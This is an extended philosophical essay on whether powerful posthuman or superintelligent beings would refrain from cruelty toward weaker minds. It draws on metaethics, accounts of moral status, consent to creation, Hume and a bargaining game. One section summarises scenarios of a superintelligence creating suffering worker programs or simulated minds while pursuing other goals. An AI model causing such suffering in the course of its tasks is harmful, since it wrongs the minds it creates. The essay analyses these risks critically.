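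Many philosophers think the Caligula example refutes Street. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a commentary on her work, reports her reply that actual humans are very unlikely to have the perfectly harmonious beliefs and values that the example requires. She adds that his reasons would probably seem less counterintuitive if people imagined such a Caligula in full and vivid detail. She also holds that his reasons are his alone, and that other people have every reason to stop him.

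These replies make her view easier to accept, but they would not help the victims of a superintelligent Caligula. If a human torturer loves his children, an argument can appeal to that love. A posthuman that can edit its own mind could remove any feelings that conflict with its cruelty. Other people would still have reasons to stop him, but those reasons would do little for his victims if no one were able to act on them.

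Her discussion of Parfit's Tuesday man contains a smaller case of the same kind. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports her point that, on one reading, his preferences change at midnight, so he spends Tuesday regretting the agonising operation he scheduled. His earlier selves are then plotting to make his Tuesday self suffer. The Tuesday self can't retaliate against the Monday self, whose plans may be perfectly consistent.

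Realists answer that Caligula's values are consistent but wrong. Street compares people who believe this to someone who is sure they hold the winning lottery ticket. Countless sets of values are coherent, including Caligula's and those of a man who cares only about counting blades of grass. If moral truth is independent of all of them, she argues, realists have no reason to think their own set is the true one. *Moral Lottery* (2011) responds that people give lottery tickets equal odds because they know how lotteries work. They have no comparable reason to give every set of values an equal chance of being true, so a realist can think torture is far more likely to be bad than good.

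That seems a fair defence of the realist's confidence. But Caligula can defend his own confidence the same way, by giving high odds to his own values. The reply explains how humans might be right, but not how he would find out. To converge with them, he would need an argument that could persuade him given his current values, and the example stipulates that he has already made every correction that logic and the facts require.

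Someone who found out that cruelty to weaker minds is wrong might still be cruel to them. Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that knowing as a fact what one ought to do does not settle what to do.

### Free parameters and random walks

The example of Caligula shows that convergence could fail, but a civilisation of Caligulas is not the most likely future. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against WAM-convergence among ordinary people who reflect sincerely and with excellent help.

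If moral realism is true, the moral truth may seem alien to us. The Forethought essay describes someone about to buy their partner a birthday present. This person suspects that, after countless years of reflection, they could no longer justify favouring their partner over anybody else and would spend the money differently. Most people would still buy the present. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that many would see their more reflective selves as undesirable strangers and ignore their advice.

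A rule against torture is one of the least alien things the moral truth could contain, so this half of the argument challenges it only to a limited extent. It is a stronger challenge to the broad claim about cruelty. If a trillion simple digital minds mattered as much as a trillion humans, acting on that truth could require very large sacrifices, and people might treat that conclusion the way they treat the advice about the present.

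If antirealism is true, reflection may not lead people to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse focus on subjectivism, the view that what is right or good depends on people's own attitudes. In its simplest form, one outcome is better than another if and only if I prefer it. But I want myself in particular not to starve, and you want the same for yourself, so a future society can't share everyone's present preferences. A more sophisticated version, such as Smith's, appeals to what people would prefer after some idealised process of reflection. If one process is objectively correct, this version brings back the kind of objectivity subjectivists set out to avoid, but if each person chooses their own process, they may reach different conclusions.

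MacAskill and Moorhouse call the choices that logic and facts leave open "free parameters". Some concern values:

- what makes a life go well
- whether anything matters apart from welfare
- how to trade different goods off against one another
- whether the thousandth unit of a good adds as much value as the first

Others concern the method of reflection:

- how to resolve conflicts among one's own preferences, or whether to bother
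- how much weight intuitions get against a simple theory
- which arguments count as persuasive
- how far from their present views people are willing to let reflection take them

The last of these matters a lot for cruelty. One person might decide in advance to reject any argument that leads to approving of torture, while another might promise to accept whatever conclusion the argument leads to.

The Forethought essay compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still near each other, but if they walk a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction leaves them far apart. Humans have done very little moral reflection, so their present agreement may only mean that nobody has gone far yet. In a footnote, the essay models each person's views as a point that moves at random on a plane, with everyone starting at the same place.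 The expected distance between two people is always √2 times the expected distance of either one from the start. It grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would put them ten times as far apart.

The model contains nothing that would pull views together, so it can't be evidence that real reflection lacks such a pull. Suppose instead each person's view wanders at random but also drifts towards a common point, faster the further away it is. The expected distance between two people's views then levels off instead of continuing to grow, and in the long run it makes no difference where either person began. Which model is closer to real reflection depends on whether thinkers keep encountering the same considerations whatever views they hold.

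### What a ban on cruelty needs

Agreeing on a nearly ideal future means giving the same answers to many questions. Suppose there are twenty, and any two reflective people have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each. Their chance of agreeing on all twenty is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If only one of the questions is about torture, their chance of agreeing on torture is still 90%. These figures are invented, but they show how having many questions to settle could make full agreement unlikely without much affecting agreement about torture.

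The random walk is more dangerous to a ban. If a straight line on the plane separates the views that permit torture from those that forbid it, a point that wanders with no pull will eventually cross the line with probability 1, however far away it starts. After a very long time, it is about as likely to be on one side as the other. So even a ban on torture will last only if something holds views in place.

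Pain is the most promising candidate for a point of agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the idea that everyone tries to get away from pain, which would give even antirealists something to converge on. They reply that people value some experiences that are aversive in other contexts, such as intense exercise and sad films. In the same series, *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) adds that researchers have induced a strong desire for painful stimuli in mice. These examples are good reasons not to rank experiences by how attractive they feel, but much weaker reasons to doubt that torture is bad, since a runner, unlike a torture victim, chose the experience and can stop.

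The bigger difficulty is that being averse to one's own pain doesn't make a person averse to anyone else's. Caligula tortures people because he knows how much they hate it. The pull towards a shared ethics would be stronger if badness were part of the experience itself, so that feeling agony inclined anyone to believe that agony is bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this view has some merit but advise against being confident in it. If the view is true, the pull would affect aliens and machines as well as humans, provided that they could feel pain and believed it was bad in the same way in other minds.

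They also doubt the common view that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. They argue that shared human preferences are far too weak to guide everyone to the same tiny target. That argument does not apply to a ban on torture, which is a large target. Humans might well agree on such a ban because of what they have in common, while a civilisation descended from something else might not.

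People can also oppose cruelty without agreeing on why it is wrong. Answering readers' questions in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse contrasts people who want the future to remain recognisably human with people who hope for radically different successors. Both groups want to prevent obvious catastrophes from advanced AI, but they may disagree profoundly about what should come next. Similarly, a Christian, a Kantian and a utilitarian could all oppose torture for unrelated reasons.

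But each added view can only shrink the set of acts that all the views forbid or leave it unchanged. Caligula forbids nothing on the list, so including him leaves that set empty. We can therefore hope only for overlap among nearly all the views that reflective beings would actually hold, but several serious views allow suffering.

Retributivists think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even if this deters nobody. Aquinas held that the blessed in heaven would rejoice at the punishment of the damned, though they would rejoice in divine justice and their own deliverance, not in the pain itself. Most weaker minds have done nothing to deserve punishment, and most retributivists want the penalty to fit the crime, so this view threatens few of them. The exceptions are minds created to be punished, such as copies of a dead tyrant. A retributivist would have to decide whether a copy is guilty of what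 the original did, and whether other copies still deserve punishment after one has been punished.

Aesthetic reasons for cruelty are easier to deal with. Nietzsche wrote in *The Birth of Tragedy* (1872) that existence is justified only as an aesthetic phenomenon, and a posthuman with that outlook might want a history full of tragedy. It could usually have one by using characters who act out suffering without feeling it. That would satisfy anyone who cares only about how the tragedy looks, but not someone who, like many thoughtful people, finds a real sacrifice nobler than an acted one.

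Religious reasons may be the hardest to exclude, because so many people already accept them. John Hick argued in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966) that God permits suffering because people develop morally by struggling in a world that contains it. Anyone who accepts this thinks a creator can be justified in leaving plague and famine in a world, and posthumans who created one could claim the same justification. Believers can reply that God has knowledge and authority that no posthuman has, or that God can compensate the victims afterwards, though a posthuman simulator might be able to compensate them too.

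Finally, a view can count suffering as bad but easy to outweigh. Taking moral uncertainty into account, MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering should get about four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness. Even at ten times the weight, a creator could justify a year of agony with slightly more than ten years of equally intense bliss. If the view adds up everyone's happiness and suffering, the bliss could go to someone other than the one who suffered.

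Nearly all of these views would still forbid suffering that serves no purpose, or whose purpose could be achieved equally well without pain. This modest rule forbids more as technology improves. A society that can grow meat without animals has one less excuse for factory farms, and posthumans would have painless substitutes for almost everything. The only excuses left would be those that require real suffering: desert, authenticity and moral growth through hardship.

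Some commenters on MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument expected agreement for another reason. They thought that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want, especially people currently similar to them. If so, a victim's wish to be free of torture would matter to everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that both parties will have changed enormously by the end of reflection, so this expectation may be like a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be their best friend forever. The emphasis on similar people is a further problem for weaker minds, because a posthuman's sympathy for other posthumans might not extend to a simulated peasant.

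Another reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* objected to treating the best future as an island to reach, and preferred to think of society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters. On this view, the crew should make the ship better at finding good waters, even if it never reaches the island. A ban on cruelty fits this picture well, since it only requires staying out of the worst waters. Moorhouse allows for someone who wants their own corner of the universe to go well and the rest to avoid what they find morally repugnant, and who expects to get both, perhaps through moral trade. He thinks this position may be less tenable than it looks but is "not totally doomed".

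So someone can doubt that we will reach the best future without expecting a cruel one. In his summary of the essay, Will MacAskill guesses that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is something like 5–10% of what it could be. A future that falls this far short could still contain no torture. Moorhouse remarks in the thread that even today's world with all its harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

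A nearly universal ban would still leave some cruelty, and how bad that is depends on how much suffering weighs against happiness. The Forethought essay calculates this for a future in which carrying out threats uses 1% of all resources, and the same calculation applies to any other source of torment. Suppose that the 1% produces the worst suffering possible, while the other 99% belongs to people who would never torture anyone and produces as much happiness as possible. If suffering and happiness weigh the same, the future has 98% of the value it would have had with no torment. If suffering weighs ten times as much, which is MacAskill's upper figure, it has 89%. If suffering weighs a hundred times as much, the future is worse than nothing.

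## Whether the prohibition would cover weaker minds, and what consent adds

A civilisation whose members all sincerely condemn cruelty could still treat weaker minds terribly. Its members might believe that weaker minds matter less than their own, so that hurting them needs less justification. They might also cause enormous suffering while pursuing some other goal and never think of it as cruelty. Humans do both to farmed animals, and few consider themselves cruel.

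### One threshold or several

Many philosophers think that a being's moral status depends on what it can do or feel, but they disagree about how. On a graded account, beings with more of the relevant capacity have higher status. On a threshold account, all beings with enough of the capacity have equal status, even if some have much more of it than others. Voting rights work this way, since a woman of twenty and a woman of ninety are both past the voting age and each gets one vote.

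In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan defended a threshold account, on which all persons have the same moral status. He favours a Kantian idea of a person as someone who can reason about what to do and answer to others for it. Humans already differ greatly in how well they do this, but hardly anyone concludes that the wisest deserve more protection. Buchanan therefore expects improved reasoning to produce better reasoners of the same status. He also thinks anyone who believes in post-persons should say what the higher threshold would be, and that nobody has given a convincing answer.

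McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, is less sure. He imagines "supra-persons", his word for post-persons, whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He suspects Buchanan is right that having more of the same capacities would not raise anyone's status. But human self-consciousness and reasoning seem to have emerged from improvements to simpler capacities in animals, and further improvements might produce new capacities. One of his examples is the ability to experience another individual's mental states while reflecting on them from one's own point of view. He thinks it is "too congenial to be true" that humans are already above the highest possible threshold.

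Nicholas Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2012), thinks enough cognitive enhancement would probably produce post-persons. He distinguishes strong thresholds, beyond which no improvement makes any difference, from weak ones, beyond which a moderate improvement makes no difference but a large one might. A language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish uses weak thresholds. Two intermediate students may differ a lot and still belong in the same class, but one who keeps improving will move up. The equality of all humans is consistent with either kind of threshold, since no human reasons well enough to have moved up.

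*Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (Gray, 2020) adds the philosopher Stan Husi's objection to strong thresholds. A being could lose its status by losing a little of the relevant capacity, while no gain in that capacity would raise its status, and Husi finds this lopsidedness implausible. The voting age is just as lopsided, but it is a convention people adopted for convenience, and moral status isn't supposed to be one.

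Agar's evidence for a higher moral status is inductive. Rocks have none, sheep have some and persons have more. Practical reasoning could improve without limit, so he thinks it would be surprising if persons had the highest possible status. But three cases are few to generalise from, and his argument needs the step from persons to post-persons to be of the same kind as the step from sheep to persons. If persons differ from sheep because they can be accountable to one another, a post-person who is far better at this differs from persons only in degree.

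### A painful experiment

Suppose post-persons catch a disease that also affects humans, and a painful, fatal experiment on one human would give them a cure. Agar thinks post-persons might well want such experiments, because humans would be closely related to them and so would be good models of their diseases, as monkeys are of ours.

If Buchanan is right about the single threshold, the post-persons must follow the same rules as for an experiment on one of themselves. Those rules need not be absolute. McMahan supposes, for the sake of argument, that someone may kill one innocent person if that is the only way to stop the wrongful killing of about a thousand others. If the same figure held for deaths from disease, the experiment would be permissible to save a thousand post-persons but not 900.

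If there is a second threshold above ours, McMahan thinks that saving 950 or 900 post-persons might justify what saving 1,000 humans does. Justifying the killing of a post-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 humans. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that a higher status need not be alarming. If the number is 900, each post-person counts for about 1.11 humans (1,000 ÷ 900), and the human subject is nearly as safe as before.

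On a purely graded account, she could lose almost all her protection. If status were proportional to the capacity for reasoning, and post-persons had a thousand times as much of that capacity as humans (an invented figure), one post-person's life would count for as much as a thousand human lives. The experiment would then be permissible to save a single patient. If the post-persons' descendants became a thousand times more capable again, relieving a mild illness might be enough to justify it. McMahan says he knows nobody who holds a proportional view about people, although most people seem to accept degrees of status among animals and would want a better reason for killing a chimpanzee than for killing a mouse.

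Agar keeps thresholds but expects a large gap between them, because each weak threshold covers a wide range of ability. He thinks the gap would matter outside emergencies too, in what he calls "supreme opportunities", which are chances to gain a great benefit by sacrificing someone. Among humans, researchers may not kill one person to cure other people's diseases, however valuable the cure. Agar considers two explanations for this. One is that persons can reason about what to do, which would still protect humans after post-persons arrived. The other is that nobody involved has a higher status, in which case humans would lose their protection once post-persons existed.

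Agar prefers the explanation based on rank because it fits how people treat everything that ranks below them. They feed carrots to rabbits, and they perform painful experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. But this only shows what humans accept doing to beings that can't stop them. If painful experiments on monkeys are wrong, Agar is extending a pattern of mistakes. The carrots don't help his case, because carrots don't feel pain. His argument works better as a warning to people who approve of the experiments on monkeys, since they would find it hard to explain to a post-person why the same reasoning shouldn't apply to humans.

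Getting rid of ranks might not save the human subject either. David DeGrazia tentatively defends an "Interests Model" of moral status, which Douglas (2012) explains in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*. The model gives all sentient beings the same status but allows that some are owed more because they have more or stronger interests. The subject's pain would count as much as a post-person's equal pain. But she may have only fifty years left to live, while Sparrow (2012), in *The Perils of Post-Persons*, imagines creatures that live for 100,000. If only the total number of years mattered, curing one young post-person could outweigh her death about two thousand times over.

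Even strict equality does not protect her if numbers count and post-persons can multiply. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a being that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again, and asks whether it deserves the consideration due to one person or a hundred. A sick post-person who could split into a thousand could reach McMahan's figure alone.

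Gray reverses the ranking by arguing that status should follow vulnerability. Enhanced beings who could control their moods and dull their pain would be less vulnerable than humans and so would rank below them. This would protect the human subject, and it fits the common feeling that cruelty to the helpless is especially bad. But someone would have to persuade the post-persons to accept a theory that lowers their status, and a post-person dying of the disease could fairly argue that its illness made it vulnerable too.

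### Whether humans should take a post-person's word for it

Agar argues that nobody can describe the higher threshold because anyone who really understood the reasoning that makes a being a post-person would be able to do it, and would therefore be a post-person. He compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, since someone who really understands the theorem can work through the main steps of its proof. A being just below the threshold might notice that creatures like itself suffer more often than others, but be unable to grasp why this was justified.

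Agar therefore recommends that humans believe beings far more intelligent than themselves who sincerely conclude that they have a higher status. He likewise believes mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him. But he could check that claim. If x = 0.999…, then 10x = 9.999…, and subtracting the first from the second gives 9x = 9, so x = 1. On his own account, no human could check the post-persons' reasoning. Post-persons would also gain a supply of experimental subjects from their conclusion, whereas mathematicians gain nothing from theirs. The conclusion would be as congenial to post-persons as McMahan says our belief in our own higher status is to us.

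Morality also probably doesn't have experts the way mathematics does. Agar relies on Smith's idea that fully rational and informed people would agree about morality. Even if they would, it doesn't follow that the most intelligent party to a dispute can settle it by giving a verdict.

Moral status may be only shorthand for differences in what can happen to a being. A rock has no moral status because nothing can hurt it. If so, post-persons can't show that a human's agony matters less just by ranking themselves higher. They would have to find something about the agony that makes it matter less, and their intelligence doesn't change how the agony feels to the human.

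Sparrow thinks post-persons are more dangerous than Agar allows. He warns that humans might not stay above Buchanan's single threshold. How well someone must reason to be accountable depends partly on how a community lives, and humans already exclude young children who can give some reasons for what they do. Creatures that live for 100,000 years might think humans can't hold a thought long enough to reason. Sparrow also points out that Agar assumes post-persons would do only what morality permits. Humans abuse animals far more than any difference in status could justify, and he suggests that the higher class defines itself partly by having a class of beings whom everyone may mistreat.

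Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts Agar's assumption and argues that it undermines Agar's pessimism. If post-persons never wrong anybody, the fate of humans should be compared with that of monkeys in a world where people treat them only as morality allows, rather than one where people often wrong them. If morality demands enough compensation for harm, those monkeys may be no worse off than they would be without people. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, adds that even if enhancement makes ordinary humans less immune to permissible harm, it need not worsen the overall distribution of immunity. These are good arguments against Agar's claim that creating post-persons is wrong, but the greater immunity of other beings does not protect the woman in the experiment.

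### Suffering that nobody intends

The post-persons in the experiment at least ask whether they may hurt her. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) considers sadists who could use advanced technology to heal their victims and hurt them again, but it also describes ways a superintelligence could create vast numbers of suffering minds without any wish to hurt them.

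In one scenario, a superintelligence builds robots or smaller programs to work for it. Pain evolved to guide animals, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to guide a mind. A superintelligence that cared only about getting the work done might therefore build workers that feel pain. It might also leave out pleasure. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing or attacking, while joy prompts play, through which individuals gradually build skills and friendships. The superintelligence would find it useful for its workers to flee from danger, but it may not want them to make friends.

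In another scenario, which Bostrom calls "mind crime", a superintelligence harms conscious minds that it simulates. It might simulate people to study their psychology and then delete them. Or it might simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how likely it is to meet other civilisations, and so repeat all the suffering of wild animals.

A superintelligence with kind values could still create minds that suffer. Sotala and Gloor imagine one that follows classical utilitarianism and accepts Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in colonising space loses 10^14 potential lives. A day's delay would then lose 86,400 × 10^14, or about 8.6 × 10^18 lives. This superintelligence would prefer to send robots that don't suffer, but if robots that do were ready a day sooner, it might well send those instead.

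An indifferent superintelligence that knows its workers suffer is cruel in the narrow sense, even though it bears them no malice. A utilitarian one isn't, because it cares about the suffering but thinks something else matters more. A third superintelligence might not notice that its workers suffer, since it is unclear how simple a program can be and still feel pain. Even a ban on cruelty in the broad sense might not stop these last two, because the utilitarian believes the suffering is justified, and a superintelligence that hasn't noticed the suffering won't look for a justification.

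It also matters whether the suffering is a means or a by-product. If the post-persons are testing a new kind of surgery on the human, her pain is a by-product, and they can give her an anaesthetic without spoiling the results. If they are studying pain itself, they need her to feel it. But people don't always want to prevent pain that serves no purpose. Sotala and Gloor recall that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper sexual dreams, which they thought worse than the pain.

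### Whether anyone can consent to being created

Consent can justify treatment that would otherwise be cruel, as when a volunteer understands a painful experiment and freely agrees to it. But a superintelligent civilisation might create many of the minds that it makes suffer, and a mind cannot consent to being created because it does not exist yet.

McMahan would reject a creator's claim that it did these minds a favour by creating them. He argues that existing can't be better for a person than never existing, because if they had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse.

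A created person also can't easily complain of being made worse off. Gregory Kavka, in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), imagined a couple who accept $50,000 from a slaveholder to have a child who will be his slave. The child's life is worth living, and without the deal the child would never have existed, so the deal hasn't made the child worse off. It still seems clearly wrong. If it is, a creator can wrong someone without making them worse off.

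In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), Seana Shiffrin imagined a rich man who can share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island only by dropping cubes of gold from a plane. One cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man may be better off overall, since the gold is worth millions, but he never agreed to the risk, and Shiffrin thought the donor had wronged him. Breaking someone's arm without asking is much easier to justify when it saves them from something worse, as when a rescuer has to drag an unconscious man from a wreck, but creating someone doesn't save them from anything. Shiffrin concluded that having children is less innocent than it looks, though not that people should stop having them.

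Unlike parents, posthumans could pause a simulated life, explain the situation, ask whether the person wanted to go on, and erase the memory of the conversation if the answer was yes. But a person who goes on only because the alternative is deletion has hardly consented to the suffering. To make the choice fair, the posthumans would have to offer a decent life elsewhere.

### Hypothetical consent and trustees

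When people can't ask for consent, they often appeal to hypothetical consent, meaning what someone would agree to if they could understand and choose freely. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious accident victim relies on it. The surgeon has good evidence that the patient would agree, since almost everybody wants to live, and the patient can complain on waking up. But Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weaker sort. The patient's interest in staying alive, rather than hypothetical consent, justifies the operation.

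If the stronger party decides what the weaker one would agree to, it can easily find consent to whatever it already wants to do. Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that rulers who claim to speak for people's "real" selves can ignore their actual wishes, and even torture them, on behalf of those selves. Gray describes Buchanan's related worry that enhanced beings, even if they had no higher status than ordinary people, might treat ordinary people paternalistically, as people now treat the severely disabled.

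This danger is greater on Agar's account of post-persons. Suppose the post-persons claim that the woman in their experiment would agree to it if she fully understood their reasons. According to Agar, anyone who fully understood those reasons would be a post-person, and might want the cure as much as they do. The imagined consent would then come from someone very unlike her. It would be safer to ask what she would agree to given her own values and facts she can grasp, and to treat an actual refusal as final.

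T. M. Scanlon's moral theory allows for another way to represent the weak. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he held that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. A dog can't reject a principle, so Scanlon considered whether a trustee might reject one on its behalf. The trustee can look for good reasons to reject the principle without having to guess whether the victim would consent. A trustee for a simulated peasant could reject a principle that allows plague for the sake of historical curiosity, because the peasant would suffer the plague and learn nothing from it.

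The trustee would find it harder to object to the peasant's creation, since a successful objection would leave no peasant to represent. It is also unclear who would appoint the trustee, and nobody will appoint one for a program they don't believe can suffer. Human courts can remove a trustee who betrays a child's interests, but weaker minds may have no court that their creators must obey.

### Minds that want to serve

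Creators could avoid this guesswork by making minds that consent to their treatment. In Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), a cow that wants to be eaten comes to the table and recommends parts of its own body. Steve Petersen defended a milder version in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), arguing that it could be permissible to build robots that want to do our chores, even if the robots are persons. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza replied in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020) that people who create beings with human-like moral status should make them able to appreciate their own worth and explore values other than the ones they were given.

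A ban on cruelty would not help a servant who enjoys its work, because it isn't suffering. If its creators have wronged it, they did so by dominating it. But a servant can want to serve and still suffer. For example, a robot that longs to explore a volcano may be in agony when it gets there. People respect human volunteers who accept pain for a cause, partly because the volunteers could have decided the cause wasn't worth it. If the people who benefit from the robot's work also designed its longing, its agreement shows only that the design worked.

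Petersen could point out that states also encourage patriotism in the soldiers who will die for them. The comparison is fair, and it is one reason to worry about how states recruit soldiers. But soldiers can lose faith in a war, and some desert, whereas a posthuman designer could make sure that its servants never did either.

### Whether it would be wrong to create the human race

Douglas describes a case that seems to support Bostrom's appeal to the common view that humanity's existence is good. A godlike observer must decide whether to add people to a world that has all of today's sentient animals but no humans. The people would make the animals' lives worse without compensating them, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas thinks it is not at all clear that adding people would be wrong.

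But the people who now judge humanity's existence to be good don't include the children who died of plague, and they have a personal stake in the answer. Robert Adams pointed out in *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil* (1979) that without the evils of the past, different people would have been born. Probably nobody alive today would exist without the Black Death, so someone who is glad to be alive may find it hard to wish it had never happened. But that doesn't mean a person who could have stopped it in 1347 should have let it spread.

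A simulator could also create people without the plague, an option Bostrom's comparison leaves out. They would be different people, but McMahan thinks that if one of two individuals will exist, there is a strong reason to choose the one who would have the better life. This reason doesn't depend on either of them being worse off for never existing. He also finds it plausible, though not certain, that someone could accept this reason without having any significant reason to create anyone.

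If McMahan is right, the value of human life might justify simulating people, but it would not justify giving them the plague when a happier history was just as easy to run. The simulator would need another reason to choose this history, such as accuracy, and would have to show that accuracy was worth the suffering of everyone who caught the plague.

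## Why the powerful would restrain themselves toward those who cannot resist

A simulated peasant cannot hurt the posthuman who gives him the plague. Hume imagined a similar relationship in *Of Justice*, a chapter of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). In his example, humans live among rational creatures so weak in body and mind that they could never make humans feel the effects of their resentment, however badly humans provoked them. In his view, the laws of humanity would require humans to give these creatures "gentle usage", but humans would owe them no justice. The creatures would have no rights or property and would have to hand over whatever humans wanted, with only human compassion and kindness to protect them.

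Hume thought people obey rules about property and promises because the rules make society work, and that the rules lose their force wherever they stop being useful. After a shipwreck, for example, nobody does wrong by taking whatever will save them, no matter who owned it. If nature supplied everything in unlimited abundance, nobody would have thought of property. Similarly, those who have nothing to fear from weaker creatures gain nothing by binding themselves with rules on how to treat them. A posthuman civilisation could easily have both the abundance and the unequal power.

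Hume thought that humans plainly stand in this relation to animals, but his other two examples are less simple. He wrote that the superiority of Europeans over American Indians "tempted us to imagine" that the relation held there too, and that Europeans threw off the restraints of humanity along with those of justice. People who could rely only on gentle treatment therefore did not receive it. In his third example, men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery, but women could commonly win over individual men and break up the men's alliance.

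Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, argues that Hume had women in mind. His earlier *Treatise* did not make equality of power a condition of justice, but it had a chapter on the special duties of chastity that society imposed on women, which raised the question of whether women had any part in making the rules they lived under. Baier also notes that Hume's creatures are rational enough to obey orders and to resent their position. Rules can protect those who had no part in making them, as laws protect children. On her most charitable reading, Hume meant only that the weak can't depend on rules the strong make for their own benefit.

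Hume's defenders can say that humane feeling still protects the creatures. But Ridge (2011), in *Hume, The Circumstances of Justice, and Paternalism*, objects that Hume's best reply to his critics commits him to "an odious form of paternalism". Masters who owe the creatures kindness but not justice may do whatever they think is good for them, and the creatures have no right to refuse it.

Hume could be defended by supposing that his creatures wouldn't mind depending completely on someone more powerful. Most people find such dependence painful, but creatures that can't feel this pain won't think that kind masters have wronged them. However, Hume's remark about the creatures' resentment suggests that they would mind. This defence would also let posthumans escape justice by designing servants that are content.

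Gentle usage might be enough if the weak could count on it, but Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, argues that they can't, because humanity in Hume's sense "feels extensive, but acts narrow". People can feel for any being whose suffering reaches them through sympathy, including strangers and characters in plays, but they mostly help those close to them. They also tend to assume that a distant sufferer has someone nearer to help. Although Hume thought that fathers have a duty to care for their children and the rich a duty to share with the needy, he generally treated kindness as admirable rather than as something anyone can demand. A program suffering in a data centre, with no face or voice, would have trouble engaging anyone's sympathy.

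### Bargaining with those who have nothing to offer

David Gauthier tried to derive morality from mutual advantage in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that self-interested people have good reason to accept moral limits, because those who reliably keep agreements gain more from cooperation than those who don't. The parties bargain over the extra wealth they can produce together. Someone who can add nothing to it has nothing to bargain with, and Gauthier accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities therefore fall outside this kind of morality.

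Gauthier's theory includes a rule against making oneself better off by making others worse off, but he thought that people have reason to obey it because they expect to cooperate with one another. A simulator expects no cooperation from the peasant and so has no such reason to obey the rule when dealing with him.

Gauthier also told a story about masters who notice how much they spend on forcing their slaves to work. They offer to stop using force if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Once free, the former slaves see no reason to keep a bargain they accepted only because of the whip. The story is encouraging about human slavery, since it suggests that agreements based on force don't last and that force is expensive. A posthuman, however, might be able to force a simulated mind to do anything using almost no resources.

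A contract could still protect the weak if one of the parties to it cared about them. Parents, for instance, might refuse to join a society that allowed people to hurt their children. But the children's safety would then depend on their parents' bargaining power, and a mind that no powerful party cared about would have no protection.

### When retaliation makes restraint pay

A simple game shows how much power the weak need. Suppose a strong party and a weak one meet repeatedly. The strong party gets 3 in each round in which it restrains itself and 5 in the round in which it first exploits the weak party. The weak party then retaliates in every later round, and the strong party gets P each time. Let w be the weight the strong party gives to the next round compared with the present one. If w is 0.9, a payoff in the next round is worth 90% as much as the same payoff now, perhaps because there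 is a 10% chance that the two will never meet again.

Restraint in every round is worth

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).

Exploitation is worth 5 now and P in each later round, or

5 + Pw + Pw² + … = 5 + Pw/(1 − w).

When P is below 5, restraint is at least as good as exploitation if

w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − P).

If retaliation is fierce and P is 1, the strong party restrains itself as long as w is at least 0.5. If the weak party can only be a nuisance and P is 2.5, w must be at least 0.8. If P is 3 or more, the strong party never does better by restraining itself, because w would have to be 1 or higher. Even while suffering retaliation, it does at least as well as it would through restraint, and it has already gained 5 from exploiting the weak party.

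Thomas Hobbes thought people were close enough to equal for P to be low. He pointed out in *Leviathan* (1651) that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining forces with others. But a simulated peasant can't do anything to the simulator, so the simulator gets 5 in every round for as long as the simulation lasts.

Intelligence has two opposite effects in this game. A superintelligence may be more patient and expect to live longer, which raises w and gives it more reason to cooperate with its equals. It will also be better at preventing retaliation, which raises P. Once P reaches 3, patience no longer helps the weak. If P is 3.5 and w is 0.99, restraint is worth 300 and exploitation about 351.

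The weak do better when the strong are unsure of their own power. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the weak party can't retaliate, so exploitation keeps yielding 5 a round, and a 10% chance that it can inflict a loss of 20 in every later round. The average value of P is then 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5, and a sufficiently patient strong party will hold back. The weak might also find allies among the strong, as Hume's women did, or the strong party might fear some still stronger observer. In each case, though, someone has to be able to punish the strong party.

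### How much benevolence would be enough

If nobody can, the strong party will restrain itself only if it cares about the weak one. In the game, its concern must be worth at least 2 in each round, the difference between 5 and 3. Painless substitutes could make this difference much smaller. If exploitation yielded 3.1 instead of 5, a concern worth 0.1 would be enough.

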